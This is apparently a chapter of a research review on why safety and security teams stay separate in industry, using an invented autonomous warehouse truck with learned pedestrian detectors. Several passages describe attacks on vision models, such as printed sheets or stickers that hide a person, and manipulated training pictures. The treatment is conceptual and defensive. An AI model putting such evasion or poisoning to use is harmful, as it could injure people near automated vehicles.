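Security staff tend to describe their field as younger and weaker than safety. Evripidou, Ani and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing on the Success of Developing a Safety Culture*, interviewed 35 people with security roles in British industry between July 2022 and March 2023. They included security managers in water, energy, oil and gas, transport and shipping companies, along with consultants, service providers and regulators. Participants called safety the "number one value" and security culture "still a baby". Most of the companies had begun serious work on cybersecurity only around 2018, when new British rules on the security of essential services came in.

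The participants explained the difference by saying that the possible damage from a security lapse is harder to picture than the damage from a safety lapse. Most people would step in if they saw a colleague balancing on a ladder with a bucket, because anybody can see that the colleague may fall. Far fewer would say anything to a colleague who had left a laptop unlocked. If this is right, security will lag behind safety even in companies whose managers value it, because it depends on staff recognising dangers they cannot see.

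Colleagues also saw security as a blocker that delays projects and takes them over budget. The participants attributed this to projects bringing in security at the last minute. Late involvement can reinforce itself, because a security engineer who joins late has to ask for changes that delay the project, which gives the next project manager a reason to put off involving security.

One interviewee in Japan called safety and security "different religions" and pointed out that safety had existed for 100 years. Another company gives protecting life, which it assigns to safety, priority over protecting assets, which it assigns to security. This ranking is sensible if security measures protect only assets, but the signature check on the truck's updates protects people from being run over. A company that treats the check as asset protection will rank it too low, even though it is right to put life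 first.

Safety's high standing can also help security. Evripidou and colleagues found that security staff often "piggybacked" on the existing safety culture. One security manager worked with the safety team to send messages about cybersecurity, because the safety team knew the plant's technology and could reach its engineers and operators. Explaining what an attack could do to safety also helped persuade plant staff to take security seriously. Some participants did not think security should become as prominent as safety, so equal standing may be the wrong goal. It would be enough if security engineers could challenge safety decisions that an attack could undo.

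Interviewees in several studies described money as a constraint. Every interviewee in the car industry study said that the project's budget limits what a company does about security, and that it addresses the most severe consequences first. An interviewee at one of the Japanese suppliers said there was no money to investigate vulnerabilities. The paper adds that budgets "fall" after an incident, which is probably a literal translation of a Japanese expression for granting money. If so, this company pays for security once it has suffered damage, which gives its security team little chance to contribute to a new design.

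Most respondents in Japan said their companies had almost nobody who knew both fields well enough to mediate between the two teams. One described the specialists as "100:0 or 0:100", never 60:40, meaning that each knew only one field. Another company trained its quality department in product security but seldom offered safety training in return. A third wanted a programme in which each side could learn from the other, but found it hard to decide what to cover.

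In the survey of safety practitioners, only four respondents said they knew a method for analysing security threats, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack. Yet the respondents mostly agreed that safety depends on security, that a lack of collaboration harms safety work, and that the two groups rarely interact when setting requirements or during assurance. They were less sure whether security depends on safety.

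Gleirscher and Nyokabi recruited respondents through online groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, and estimate that between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the people in each channel replied. About 95 of the 124 respondents answered the questions on security, which asked how far they agreed with ready-made statements. Their answers are therefore opinions about collaboration and do not measure how often it took place. The figure of four is more reliable because it concerns what the respondents themselves knew, although it dates from 2017.

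More recent work suggests that the shortage persists. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which experts judged a new way of combining safety and security models. It reports that all the participants had at least three years of experience in modelling safety, but that their security background was weaker. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study based on focus groups with Croatian companies that assemble industrial control systems, cites earlier research that found poor communication between departments and a lack of people who can secure such systems.

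### Two long-established functions in nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful test of whether these problems fade as security matures, because its operators have employed both safety engineers and guards for decades. In *Integrated management of safety and security (IMSS) in the nuclear industry*, Ylönen and Björkman (2023) interviewed safety and security experts from two Finnish power companies and the national nuclear safety authority, and compared the results with those from the chemical sites.

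Security still ranked below safety, and specialists did not identify or assess the two kinds of risk together, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency supports combining safety and security management. Ylönen and Björkman also found an assumption that a company's culture would bring the two together automatically.

Age alone, then, does not lead to joint analysis of safety and security. The test is imperfect because the study covers both cybersecurity and the guarding of nuclear sites, and cybersecurity is much younger. But physical security is long established, so immaturity cannot easily explain why its risks are also treated separately.

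In *A Realist Ethnography of Nuclear Security Officer Culture*, an American study, Evans (2014) found that security officers at commercial nuclear plants were isolated from other workers institutionally, physically and socially. Their attitudes, goals and procedures often conflicted with the safety culture of the same plant. Evans drew on a year of observation at commercial nuclear plants, 15 interviews with security leaders from 12 plants, and more than 58 documents.

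Security officers carry weapons, work long and unpredictable shifts, and may have to use deadly force. Their isolation is weak evidence of how a security engineer with a desk near the design team would get on, but it suggests that working on the same site for the same employer is not enough to create a shared culture. Evans took part in the work while observing it, so the account is detailed but harder to separate from one person's view.

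A Belgian nuclear research centre integrated safety and security more than most employers by putting them in one service. For *Safety and security in and through practice*, Glesner (2022) spent time there between October 2018 and June 2019, interviewing staff from the service, other employees and the national regulator, and attending meetings and training. One of the service's five units dealt with security, and the others handled different aspects of safety or the overall management system.

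During those months, only two meetings systematically brought together people from all the units. Staff used some of the same management methods for safety and security, but faced recurring tensions between trust and distrust, transparency and confidentiality, and free and restricted movement. In one meeting, the head of the site's fire brigade and a member of the security unit had to agree on how to label doors. Some doors controlled access, some held back fire or radioactivity, and some were for evacuation.

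A joint service cannot remove every conflict, because escape and access control place opposite requirements on a door. The service did give the two specialists the same employer and, on this occasion, a shared meeting. It is unclear whether it led to better decisions, because Glesner studied only one centre and had no similar site with separate services for comparison.

### How far the samples can be trusted

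The studies heard from different people, as the following comparison shows.

| Study | Period | Who took part | What they reported about joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 2017 | Eight people in the car and avionics industries, mostly safety managers | No joint risk analysis; set points for comparison at one company |
| Gleirscher and Nyokabi | 2017 | 124 safety practitioners in several industries | Little contact over requirements and assurance |
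| Glesner | 2018–2019 | Safety, security and other staff at one nuclear research centre, and its regulator | One service for both, with recurring tensions |
| Hollerer and colleagues | Published 2021 | Six Austrian automation companies | Varied methods, at least one of which covered both |
| Ylönen and colleagues | Published 2022 | 23 interviews on hazardous chemical sites | Some joint structures, but often separate risk analyses |
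| Evripidou and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 35 people with security roles in British industry | Little integration of the two cultures |
| Ylönen and Björkman | Published 2023 | Experts from two nuclear power companies and a regulator | No joint identification or assessment of risks |
| Tahara and colleagues | January 2025 | Seven people at five Japanese suppliers, mostly security staff | Mostly separate risk assessments |

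The Japanese study may be one-sided because most of its participants were security staff, who might exaggerate how badly others treat them. Five of the seven had security jobs, and one was a developer who only filled in a questionnaire. The only participant with a safety title, a "safety leader", had more than 20 years of experience in security and at most two in safety, according to the paper's list of participants. The interviewer took notes but did not record the interviews, and the researchers sorted the answers partly by a framework they had already designed for resolving such conflicts.

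The car industry study had the opposite bias because most of its interviewees were safety managers. They had little reason to exaggerate the neglect of security, particularly those who were also responsible for security. Yet both groups described security work as late, underfunded and separate from the hazard analysis. Because the two groups had different interests, their agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone. The evidence is strongest for the order in which work starts and the lack of a joint analysis, which both groups could observe directly, and weaker for explanations such as culture.

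Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If a share p of all companies carried out a joint risk analysis, the chance that none of eight randomly chosen companies did so would be

(1 − p)⁸

which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.31. Even with a random sample, then, the finding that none of the eight had a joint analysis would be compatible with nearly a third of companies having one. The two integrated approaches among the eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The sample was not random, since the researchers found the interviewees through the industrial network of their own project, so the real uncertainty is greater still. The interviews are good at showing what kinds of arrangement exist, but they cannot show how common each one is.

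Some of the most useful cases are confidential. Interviewee G would not describe how the company's security teams worked with the safety process, so one of only two integrated approaches in that study remains unknown. The Japanese companies could check the notes and limit what the researchers disclosed, and a confidentiality agreement kept Glesner from publishing transcripts. Companies with effective arrangements may prefer not to explain them to competitors or attackers, which would make industry look worse than it is. But companies that have something to hide, or have done no work on the subject, can turn down an interview, which would have the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

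The biggest gap is that none of these studies measured outcomes, such as the interactions that separate analyses missed, the extra cost of late changes, or the accidents and attacks that joint work prevented. They recorded experienced specialists' opinions that collaboration helps. These opinions are plausible, but specialists cannot easily report an interaction that nobody noticed. To find missed interactions, a researcher would need the hazard log and the threat analysis for the same product, and an independent list of ways an attack could affect its safety. The researcher could then count how many items on the list appeared in neither document, and see whether companies such as H's missed fewer than the others.

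## Who looks after the safety and security of a learned component?

The truck's detector brings a third group into the project, the people who collect and label the pictures and train the network. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the European Union who help build machine-learning products. The interviewees included data collectors, labellers, data engineers, data scientists and compliance officers. In the truck project, some people in these roles would work for the supplier and others for the contractors who label the pictures.

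Many of the people who look after a learned component have little training in safety or security. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, questioned staff at European start-ups. Of the 14 who described their education, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had attended any on security. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, spoke to an instructor who taught software students fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The instructor saw no sign that the students used it in their later work.

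### What the data team decides

The data team makes decisions that neither a hazard analysis nor a threat analysis fully covers. The methods of the two analyses suggest roughly the following division on the truck.

| Decision | Example | What the safety team normally sees | What the security team normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Which warehouses and shifts the training pictures come from | A summary of the conditions covered | Where the supplier stores the pictures and who can open them |
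| Labels | Whether a half-hidden person counts as a pedestrian | Little beyond the test results | The contractors' access rights |
| Test data | Which pictures to keep out of training | The test score | Little |
| Threshold | How high a score must be before the truck brakes | The number, if it is in the requirements | A setting to protect from tampering |
| Retraining | When to train a new version, and on what | A new version to assess | A new file to sign |

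The safety team mostly receives results, while the security team mostly looks after files and access to them. Neither team necessarily learns why the data team chose a particular threshold or left out a particular warehouse. A company can arrange this differently, for instance by having a safety engineer approve every threshold change.

The threshold is a good example of why the reasons matter. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found that data scientists typically judged their models by general measures of performance, such as the F1 score. For the detector, this would be

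F1 = (2 × people found) / (2 × people found + false marks + people missed)

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses five of them and marks 60 things that are not people. At 0.7, it misses 20 people and makes only ten false marks. The F1 score is about 0.968 at the lower threshold and 0.985 at the higher one. A data scientist who relied on this score would choose the threshold that misses four times as many people, because the formula gives equal weight to a missed person and a false mark, which a safety engineer would weigh very differently.

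The choice of test data is even harder to see from outside. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people at one carmaker about data leakage, which occurs when the same or very similar data ends up in both training and testing. A network can then score well by recognising pictures it has practically seen before. One engineer had caused leakage by pooling pictures from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70 per cent to training and 30 per cent to validation.

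Suppose the truck's camera takes ten nearly identical pictures of each encounter, and the supplier splits them the same way. For a picture in the test set to have no near-copy in the training set, the other nine must all have gone to the test set too. The probability of that is

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002

Almost every test picture therefore has a near-copy in the training data. A perfect score would be very weak evidence that the detector works on people it has never seen, but the safety engineer who receives the score cannot tell this from the number.

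At the carmaker, all six people who worked with data or models said they took leakage into account, and all had encountered it in industry, academic or personal projects. One of the two system designers did not consider it, because designing the architecture did not require it. The designers and the two verification engineers thought more about whether the data covered every relevant situation. The industry cases were found in feasibility studies or pilots, long before production. The data staff therefore seem able to catch many of these mistakes themselves, but the rest of the company depends on them to do so.

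Written requirements and risk assessments can fall behind when a learned component is retrained. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on automotive perception. They found that changes to accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty often reached the product before anyone updated the written requirements. Frequent software updates also left a backlog of incomplete testing, and risk assessments lagged behind new methods. Months after the data team changed the truck's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the hazard log could still list the old value.

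### Who acts on a harmful error

Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people about hazard analysis for AI and interviewed eight. Four worked in industry, including the safety lead of a large autonomous vehicle company, three advised industry clients, and one was an instructor. All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal, tracked process for doing so.

Some of the companies had a safety team, while others expected every employee to think about safety. In one company that expected this of everyone, the team usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team, because they didn't consider the systems engineers "technical enough". So even where a safety team exists, it may not get the information it needs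 about a learned component.

Another participant said that many small companies employ only data scientists and expect them to do the rest of the engineering. The data scientists may see this as outside their job, or have no experience of building large software systems. At a truck supplier with only data scientists, the people who train the detector would also have to work out what the truck should do when the detector fails.

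These eight people probably come from companies that are more open about hazards than most. Two asked to see the questions in advance to check that they were allowed to answer, and Martelaro and colleagues suspect that fear of liability kept others away. The researchers also heard that some organisations had avoided looking for hazards so that they wouldn't be blamed for them later.

People who build models can use safety methods once they know them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports on 30 interviews with industry practitioners about the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced two methods from safety engineering: FMEA, which lists how each part could fail and what would follow, and STPA, which looks for unsafe control of a whole system. They concluded that such methods give valuable structure to the search for risks. This supports teaching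 the methods to data staff, but a company would still have to decide who applies them.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found that teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but no role was responsible for the whole chain from the data to the system's behaviour. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. The findings come from interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked in automotive and safety-critical AI.

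One engineer's method of checking labels shows how this can happen. Automatic checks could not detect a road marking in the wrong place, and there was too much data for people to inspect it all. The team therefore trained a first model and looked for labels across all the data that disagreed strongly with its output. This finds isolated mistakes but can miss repeated ones, because the model learned from labels of the same kind.

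For example, if the truck's contractors consistently leave crouching people unlabelled, a model trained on their labels will tend to make the same omission. The truck then does not brake for someone crouching, even though each team has done its job. The contractors may have followed their instructions, the data team will have checked the labels, and the safety team will have received a good test score.

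### Who acts on an attack

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at some of them one person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

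No software library can guarantee that a network trained on a supplier's pictures will recognise a person in a patterned jacket. Yet many security analysts assumed that the common machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks, and organisations expected the companies that sold them ready-made machine-learning services to handle security. These assumptions are natural for people used to ordinary software, where a large supplier has usually tested its own code.

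Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at start-ups and asked them to draw their machine-learning systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Four said someone else was responsible for defending models against attack, for instance the client or "the other teams". Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry out such attacks. Nine believed they already used techniques that worked as a defence, although some had introduced these for other reasons. For example, they had a person check the model's output to improve quality.

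In ordinary security, by contrast, the participants took for granted that passwords and servers faced threats, and they could name defences against them. Bieringer and colleagues note that harmful attacks on models may have been rare at the time, so the participants' lack of concern about such attacks may have been reasonable.

Mink and colleagues recruited 21 data scientists, engineers and others with machine learning experience on a freelancing website and interviewed them to find out why defences were missing. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on models, and only one reported a dedicated team for dealing with them. At least four thought the job belonged to somebody else, such as a security programmer, the IT staff, the web developers or the owner of the company. Two others said nobody was responsible or nobody cared.

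The teams also knew little about one another's work. Some data scientists did not know how their data had been collected or protected, and a data engineer did not know what the models would need. A manager at a bank said that the information security team and the data scientists had never worked on a project together. The manager was not very worried about attacks on models, because the security team would be the first line of defence.

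Data scientists in the later study relied on security staff, while security analysts in the earlier one relied on software providers. If both attitudes exist in one company, both groups believe someone else has tested the model against attack, but nobody has. The two studies covered different companies, so they cannot show how often this happens.

### Comparing errors with attacks

| Study | Problem | Who people expected to act | How often the answer was nobody or someone else |
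|---|---|---|---|
| Martelaro and colleagues | Harmful errors | Engineers, a safety team or every employee | No count, but only one of eight described a formal process |
| Gopinath and colleagues | Defects in data | Each team, for its own stage | No count, but no role covered the whole chain |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Attacks | In some cases, providers of software and services | No count, but 22 of 28 organisations were not ready to assign staff |
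| Bieringer and colleagues | Attacks | In some cases, the client or other teams | Four of 15 named someone else |
| Mink and colleagues | Attacks | Security or IT staff, web developers, the company's owner or nobody | At least six of 21 |

People seem readier to accept responsibility for errors than for attacks. Each team usually accepted its part of the responsibility for errors, although nobody looked after the whole. People often denied having any responsibility for attacks. This makes sense because data scientists already measure errors every day and can reduce them, whereas testing against an attacker requires skills that most of the participants had never learned.

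However, the difference may come partly from the choice of organisations. Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke to banks, health organisations, cybersecurity firms and others, none of which made physical products such as cars or drones. When asked which attack would do the most damage, no organisation chose one that fools a model by changing a physical object, though this would be one of the first attacks to consider for the truck.

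The evidence on errors comes largely from people who work on vehicles, whereas the participants in Mink and colleagues' study mostly worked on forecasts, recommendations and the analysis of text or customer data. Only one of them mentioned the car industry, and that participant's work was forecasting finances and detecting faulty parts. Bieringer and colleagues studied only companies with fewer than 200 employees, because the two large multinationals they had tried to include refused after internal risk assessments.

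A carmaker that follows ISO/SAE 21434 may therefore assign responsibility for handling attacks more clearly than these studies suggest. But its security engineers could still know how to protect the detector file without knowing how to test the neural network inside it.

### Has responsibility become clearer?

Responsibility has become clearer for fairness and documentation, but there is little evidence that it has for attacks or for errors that could injure someone. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, work on responsible AI often depended on individual enthusiasts. From 2023, more companies had dedicated roles and regular procedures, especially for testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly, explaining its output and documenting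 how it was made.

This shows that companies can find an owner for a new concern within a few years, but that owner does not necessarily look after everything else that can go wrong with a model. Somebody who checks recruitment software for bias may know nothing about braking distances or forged updates. More than 120 of the 161 papers also reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and some recent studies found that it was unclear who owned the documentation.

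Recent evidence on attacks is much weaker. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks on models was significantly associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 in two tests) but not with a background in machine learning (p = 0.056 and 0.101). This would fit the older interviews, but the sample is too small to establish the difference, and 0.035 and 0.056 are nearly the same result even though they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Concern also doesn't imply responsibility, since a worried engineer may have no authority to change the model.

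The people who label data have even less authority. Deng and colleagues found that labellers often lacked the training to recognise fairness or safety problems. Those who did notice a problem had few ways to report it, because they worked to tight deadlines and often through an intermediary company. A contractor labelling the truck's pictures might be the first to notice that the instructions omit crouching people, but have nobody at the supplier to tell.

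## How do these divides cause interactions to be missed when a component is learned?

*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) used four kinds of relation between safety and security requirements. The truck can illustrate each of them.

| Relation | Meaning | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | One depends on the other | The truck brakes safely only if nobody can install a false detector |
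| Reinforcing | A measure for one also helps the other | A log of the detector's output helps safety engineers trace faults and security engineers notice tampering |
| Antagonistic | Requirements or measures conflict | The truck must stop when its sensors are in doubt, but strangers must not be able to stop it |
| Independent | Neither affects the other | Rounded edges on the truck and encryption of the workers' pictures |

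*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) points out that the conditional relation can run in either direction. If an overheated computer skips the signature check on updates, the truck's security depends on its safety. In the paper's case study, the relations between the same events also differed across scenarios, so a team cannot classify a pair of requirements once for all scenarios.

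When safety and security are analysed separately, there is no obvious place to record interactions between them. A hazard log lists hazards and a threat analysis lists threats, but neither lists relations between the two. Leaving out cross-references between the documents amounts to assuming that every safety requirement is independent of every security requirement.

Modelling safety and security in one diagram helps less than one might expect. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) compared 14 methods for doing this in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. Most merged attack trees with fault trees, the equivalent for failures. None added a new element specifically for interactions between safety and security, and Kolb and colleagues concluded that the nature of these interactions was "still ill-understood".

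### The truck's two analyses side by side

Suppose both of the truck's teams are competent and keep to the scope of their own standards. The supplier has added a second learned detector, which uses lidar to measure distances with laser light. The truck also makes a "safe stop" whenever its sensors seem unreliable. The two analyses might then contain these invented entries.

| Subject | Hazard analysis | Threat analysis | Missing from both |
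|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The detector misses a worker in poor light. Measure: better lamps | An intruder installs a detector that ignores people. Measure: signed files | A worker hides under a printed sheet as a joke, and the genuine detector misses them |
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens. Measure: a check for blocked pictures | An intruder changes the pictures on their way to the detector. Measure: a protected link | Somebody places an object in view that misleads the detector |
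| Miss rate | The detector misses 1 person in 10,000. Measure: slower driving near the dock | No entry | The miss rate when somebody chooses what the camera sees |
| Second detector | Lidar backs up the camera, so both rarely miss the same person | An intruder replaces the second detector's file. Measure: signed files | One object hides a person from both detectors |
| Safe stop | A sensor fails. Measure: the truck stops | An intruder halts the fleet through its server. Measure: access controls | Somebody interferes with a sensor to make the truck stop where it does harm |

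Safety and security standards already cover the interaction created by the false detector file. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team must rate the injuries an attack could cause. The current edition of IEC 61508 recommends that the safety team analyse foreseeable malevolent actions, and the coming edition will require the team to consider them. The cases in the last column are harder to catch because nobody enters a network or changes a file. The detector is the one the supplier released, but it still gives the wrong answer.

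Careful engineers might well think of some of these cases anyway. The table shows only that they could finish both analyses, with every entry correct, without thinking of them.

### Cases sorted by cause

A truck's detector can miss a crouching worker because the light is poor, because a colleague has thrown a printed sheet over them as a joke, or because somebody designed the sheet to hide them. The truck behaves the same way each time, but engineers often have to decide on the cause before they know which analysis covers the case.

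Car standards show this pattern. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019), ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, ISO/SAE 21434 with deliberate acts, and a third document with foreseeable misuse and technical shortcomings. The third document is now ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a fault.

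Poor light clearly falls under ISO 21448. The prank is harder to classify, because the standard covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A joke with a sheet could be either. The designed sheet is even harder to classify, because ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats", but a security engineer might not see printed cloth as a cybersecurity matter. Both teams would then leave it out.

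*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same grey area in other AI systems, where ordinary users sometimes enter hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. It also shows that the division between safety and security extends to research funding, since a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries.

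A published safety case shows the effect. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and wrote a complete safety case for its learned detector. The process they followed calls for 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements to test results. They do not discuss security, on the grounds that the draft of ISO 21448 excludes attacks.

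The exclusion is stated openly and is reasonable for a research demonstrator, but it leaves out questions that matter for safety. For example, SMIRK checks for inputs unlike those the detector was trained on. A security engineer would ask whether somebody could design an input that passes this check and still hides a pedestrian. The safety case does not cover this. Borg and colleagues offer the safety case for others to reuse, and a company that did so would have to add the missing analysis itself.

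Interactions are missed mainly because of the scope of the standards committees. The process in ISO 21448 can handle attacks, as *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) shows by using it to examine which parts of a system fail when an attacker has compromised some of its sensors. Vocabulary adds slightly to the problem because there is no sharp boundary between "misuse" and "abuse". Ignorance of machine learning explains very little, at least for SMIRK, whose developers trained and tested the detector themselves.

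A team could avoid the problem by starting from the missed pedestrian and listing every possible cause. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on safety and AI in vehicles, arguably permits this, because its scope covers undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies" of a learned component, and a missed pedestrian is an insufficient output whatever the cause. However, the published scope does not mention attacks, so a team could also read it as covering only accidents. ISO has marked both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 for revision, which gives the committees a chance to clarify whether attacks are covered.

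### A camera outside the protected area

IEC TR 63069 lets a safety team assume that security measures work inside the security environment. The truck's measures are signed files, passwords and a sealed service port, which stop people from changing the detector. But the camera captures whatever is in front of it, and anyone who can enter the warehouse, hang up a poster or deliver a pallet can put something there.

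Safe braking therefore depends on a kind of security that none of these measures provides. The safety team's assumption can be false for the picture even if it holds for every file and password.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, show what a joint analysis can find. They took one camera-based perception system for automated cars and carried out both a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. They started from five weaknesses of neural networks:

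- They cope badly with scenes unlike their training data.
- They need a lot of computing power.
- Their decisions are hard to explain.
- They can produce physically implausible output, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.
- Small changes to the input can upset them.

The threats in the analysis include a crafted object placed in the scene and a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the road as empty. The analysis rates both as high risks of medium feasibility because an attacker has to get physically close, though in a warehouse dozens of people are that close every day. It proposes more robust training and ways to detect manipulated input, as signatures and passwords would not help against these threats.

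An outside attacker can also get in through the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues rated uploading manipulated pictures to a training set as highly feasible. The truck's training pictures pass through contractors who work far from the warehouse. A safety engineer who drew a protected area around the truck and its server would probably not include the contractors' computers.

However, this joint analysis excludes three of the six assets that Pavlitska and colleagues identified, because the weaknesses of neural networks do not directly affect them. These are the computer that runs the network, the configuration and calibration data, and the arrangements for training and updating the model. The truck's detection threshold is configuration data, so the analysis would miss an attack that raised it. An ordinary threat analysis should catch that attack, provided that the company does not skip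 it on the assumption that the joint analysis covers everything.

The scope of their committees leads engineers to assume that security works. A safety engineer may think of the camera's surroundings as light, dust and weather, while a security engineer may expect attacks to arrive through a network. Neither has a reason to question the assumption until they learn enough about machine learning to know that a picture can mislead an intact detector, and nearly half of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had not heard of attacks on models. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher say that treating safety and security separately is "no longer feasible" because the two are so closely connected. With a learned detector, they are connected even if the truck has no network.

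### A miss rate for an input that someone can choose

A figure for chance failures does not apply to inputs an attacker chooses. This is especially easy to overlook with a learned detector, because its test result looks like a fixed property of the product.

Two detectors can have the same miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in testing but fail in different ways. One has the same small chance of missing anybody. The other always misses people with a particular appearance, such as a certain pattern on their clothes, which occurs once in 10,000 encounters. Somebody who knows about the pattern can make the second detector fail every time, but that knowledge doesn't help them against the first.

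Real detectors are somewhere between these extremes, and the score does not show where. To find out, a team has to break the results down by condition, as safety teams normally do, and also search deliberately for inputs that fail, as attack specialists do.

The two fields also combine probabilities differently. Suppose the truck can miss a person in two independent ways, with probabilities of 1% and 2%. Kolb and colleagues explain that a fault tree adds these and subtracts the overlap, which gives 2.98%. An attack tree uses the larger value, 2%, because the attacker will take the better route. An engineer who copies a figure from one tree to the other without knowing this will get a wrong total.

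The analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues contains a possible example of the confusion. One of their threats is an attacker who deliberately puts a previously unseen object in front of the car. They rate its feasibility as only medium, giving "rare input" as the reason. But rarity limits how often the car meets such an object by chance, not whether an attacker can bring one. The rating may be defensible if they meant that a suitable object is hard for an attacker to find, but the phrase does not make clear whether they did.

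Vocabulary, or the habits of thought that go with it, is the most likely explanation for this case. Separate teams cannot explain it, because the same three researchers did both analyses. Lack of expertise is also an unlikely cause, since they know machine learning well and cite their own earlier work on attacks. Safety engineers use "rare" to describe likelihood, but the word is also easy to enter in a column headed "feasibility". On a real project, team structure would add to the problem, because the data team passes the miss rate to the safety team and the security team may never see it.

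### Two detectors that fail together

Suppose that the camera detector and the lidar detector each miss 1 person in 10,000. These figures are invented. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

(1 / 10,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 100,000,000

This would be a great help to the supplier, who could test each detector for the modest rate of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million for the pair. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out what happens if the failures are not independent. For two detectors with the same miss rate p, the chance that both fail is

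p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | Chance that both miss the same person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 0.16 | About 1 in 62,000 |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the pair about 100 times worse than the simple multiplication implies, and at a correlation of 0.6 the second detector hardly helps.

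Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between failures in small networks that sorted simple images. When two networks had different training data, designs and starting values, the correlation was still 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for small photographs. Training networks to fail on different images could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to justify multiplying the networks' failure rates.

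Real sensors differ more than two views of a digit do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same recorded street scenes and noted which objects each one found. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent. Both missed the same 5.2 per cent of objects, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their failures were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. At 30 to 50 metres, the correlation is about 0.36.

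These correlations should not be applied directly to a product that misses 1 person in 10,000. The networks in both studies failed far more often than that, and Cao and colleagues counted a detection as a miss if its position was too far off. Some objects are also hard for any sensor to detect, for instance because something stands in front of them. The correlation for very rare failures could be lower or higher. Still, the studies show that a supplier needs evidence before multiplying the rates.

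By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is low enough to support a figure of 1 in 100 million takes roughly 270 million observations of both detectors. Testing the pair directly would take about as many, so the saving disappears.

Detectors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to learning. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it, and outside disturbances that coincide with worn or displaced sensors. Programs that check for one fault at a time may miss such combinations.

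The analysis so far covers only chance failures. An attacker who can try out objects on both detectors will look for one that defeats both, and the correlation measured on ordinary street scenes does not show how hard that is. The second detector may still make the attack harder, in which case a safety measure would reinforce security. But the security team would have to test this, and in the worked example it has only signed the second detector's file.

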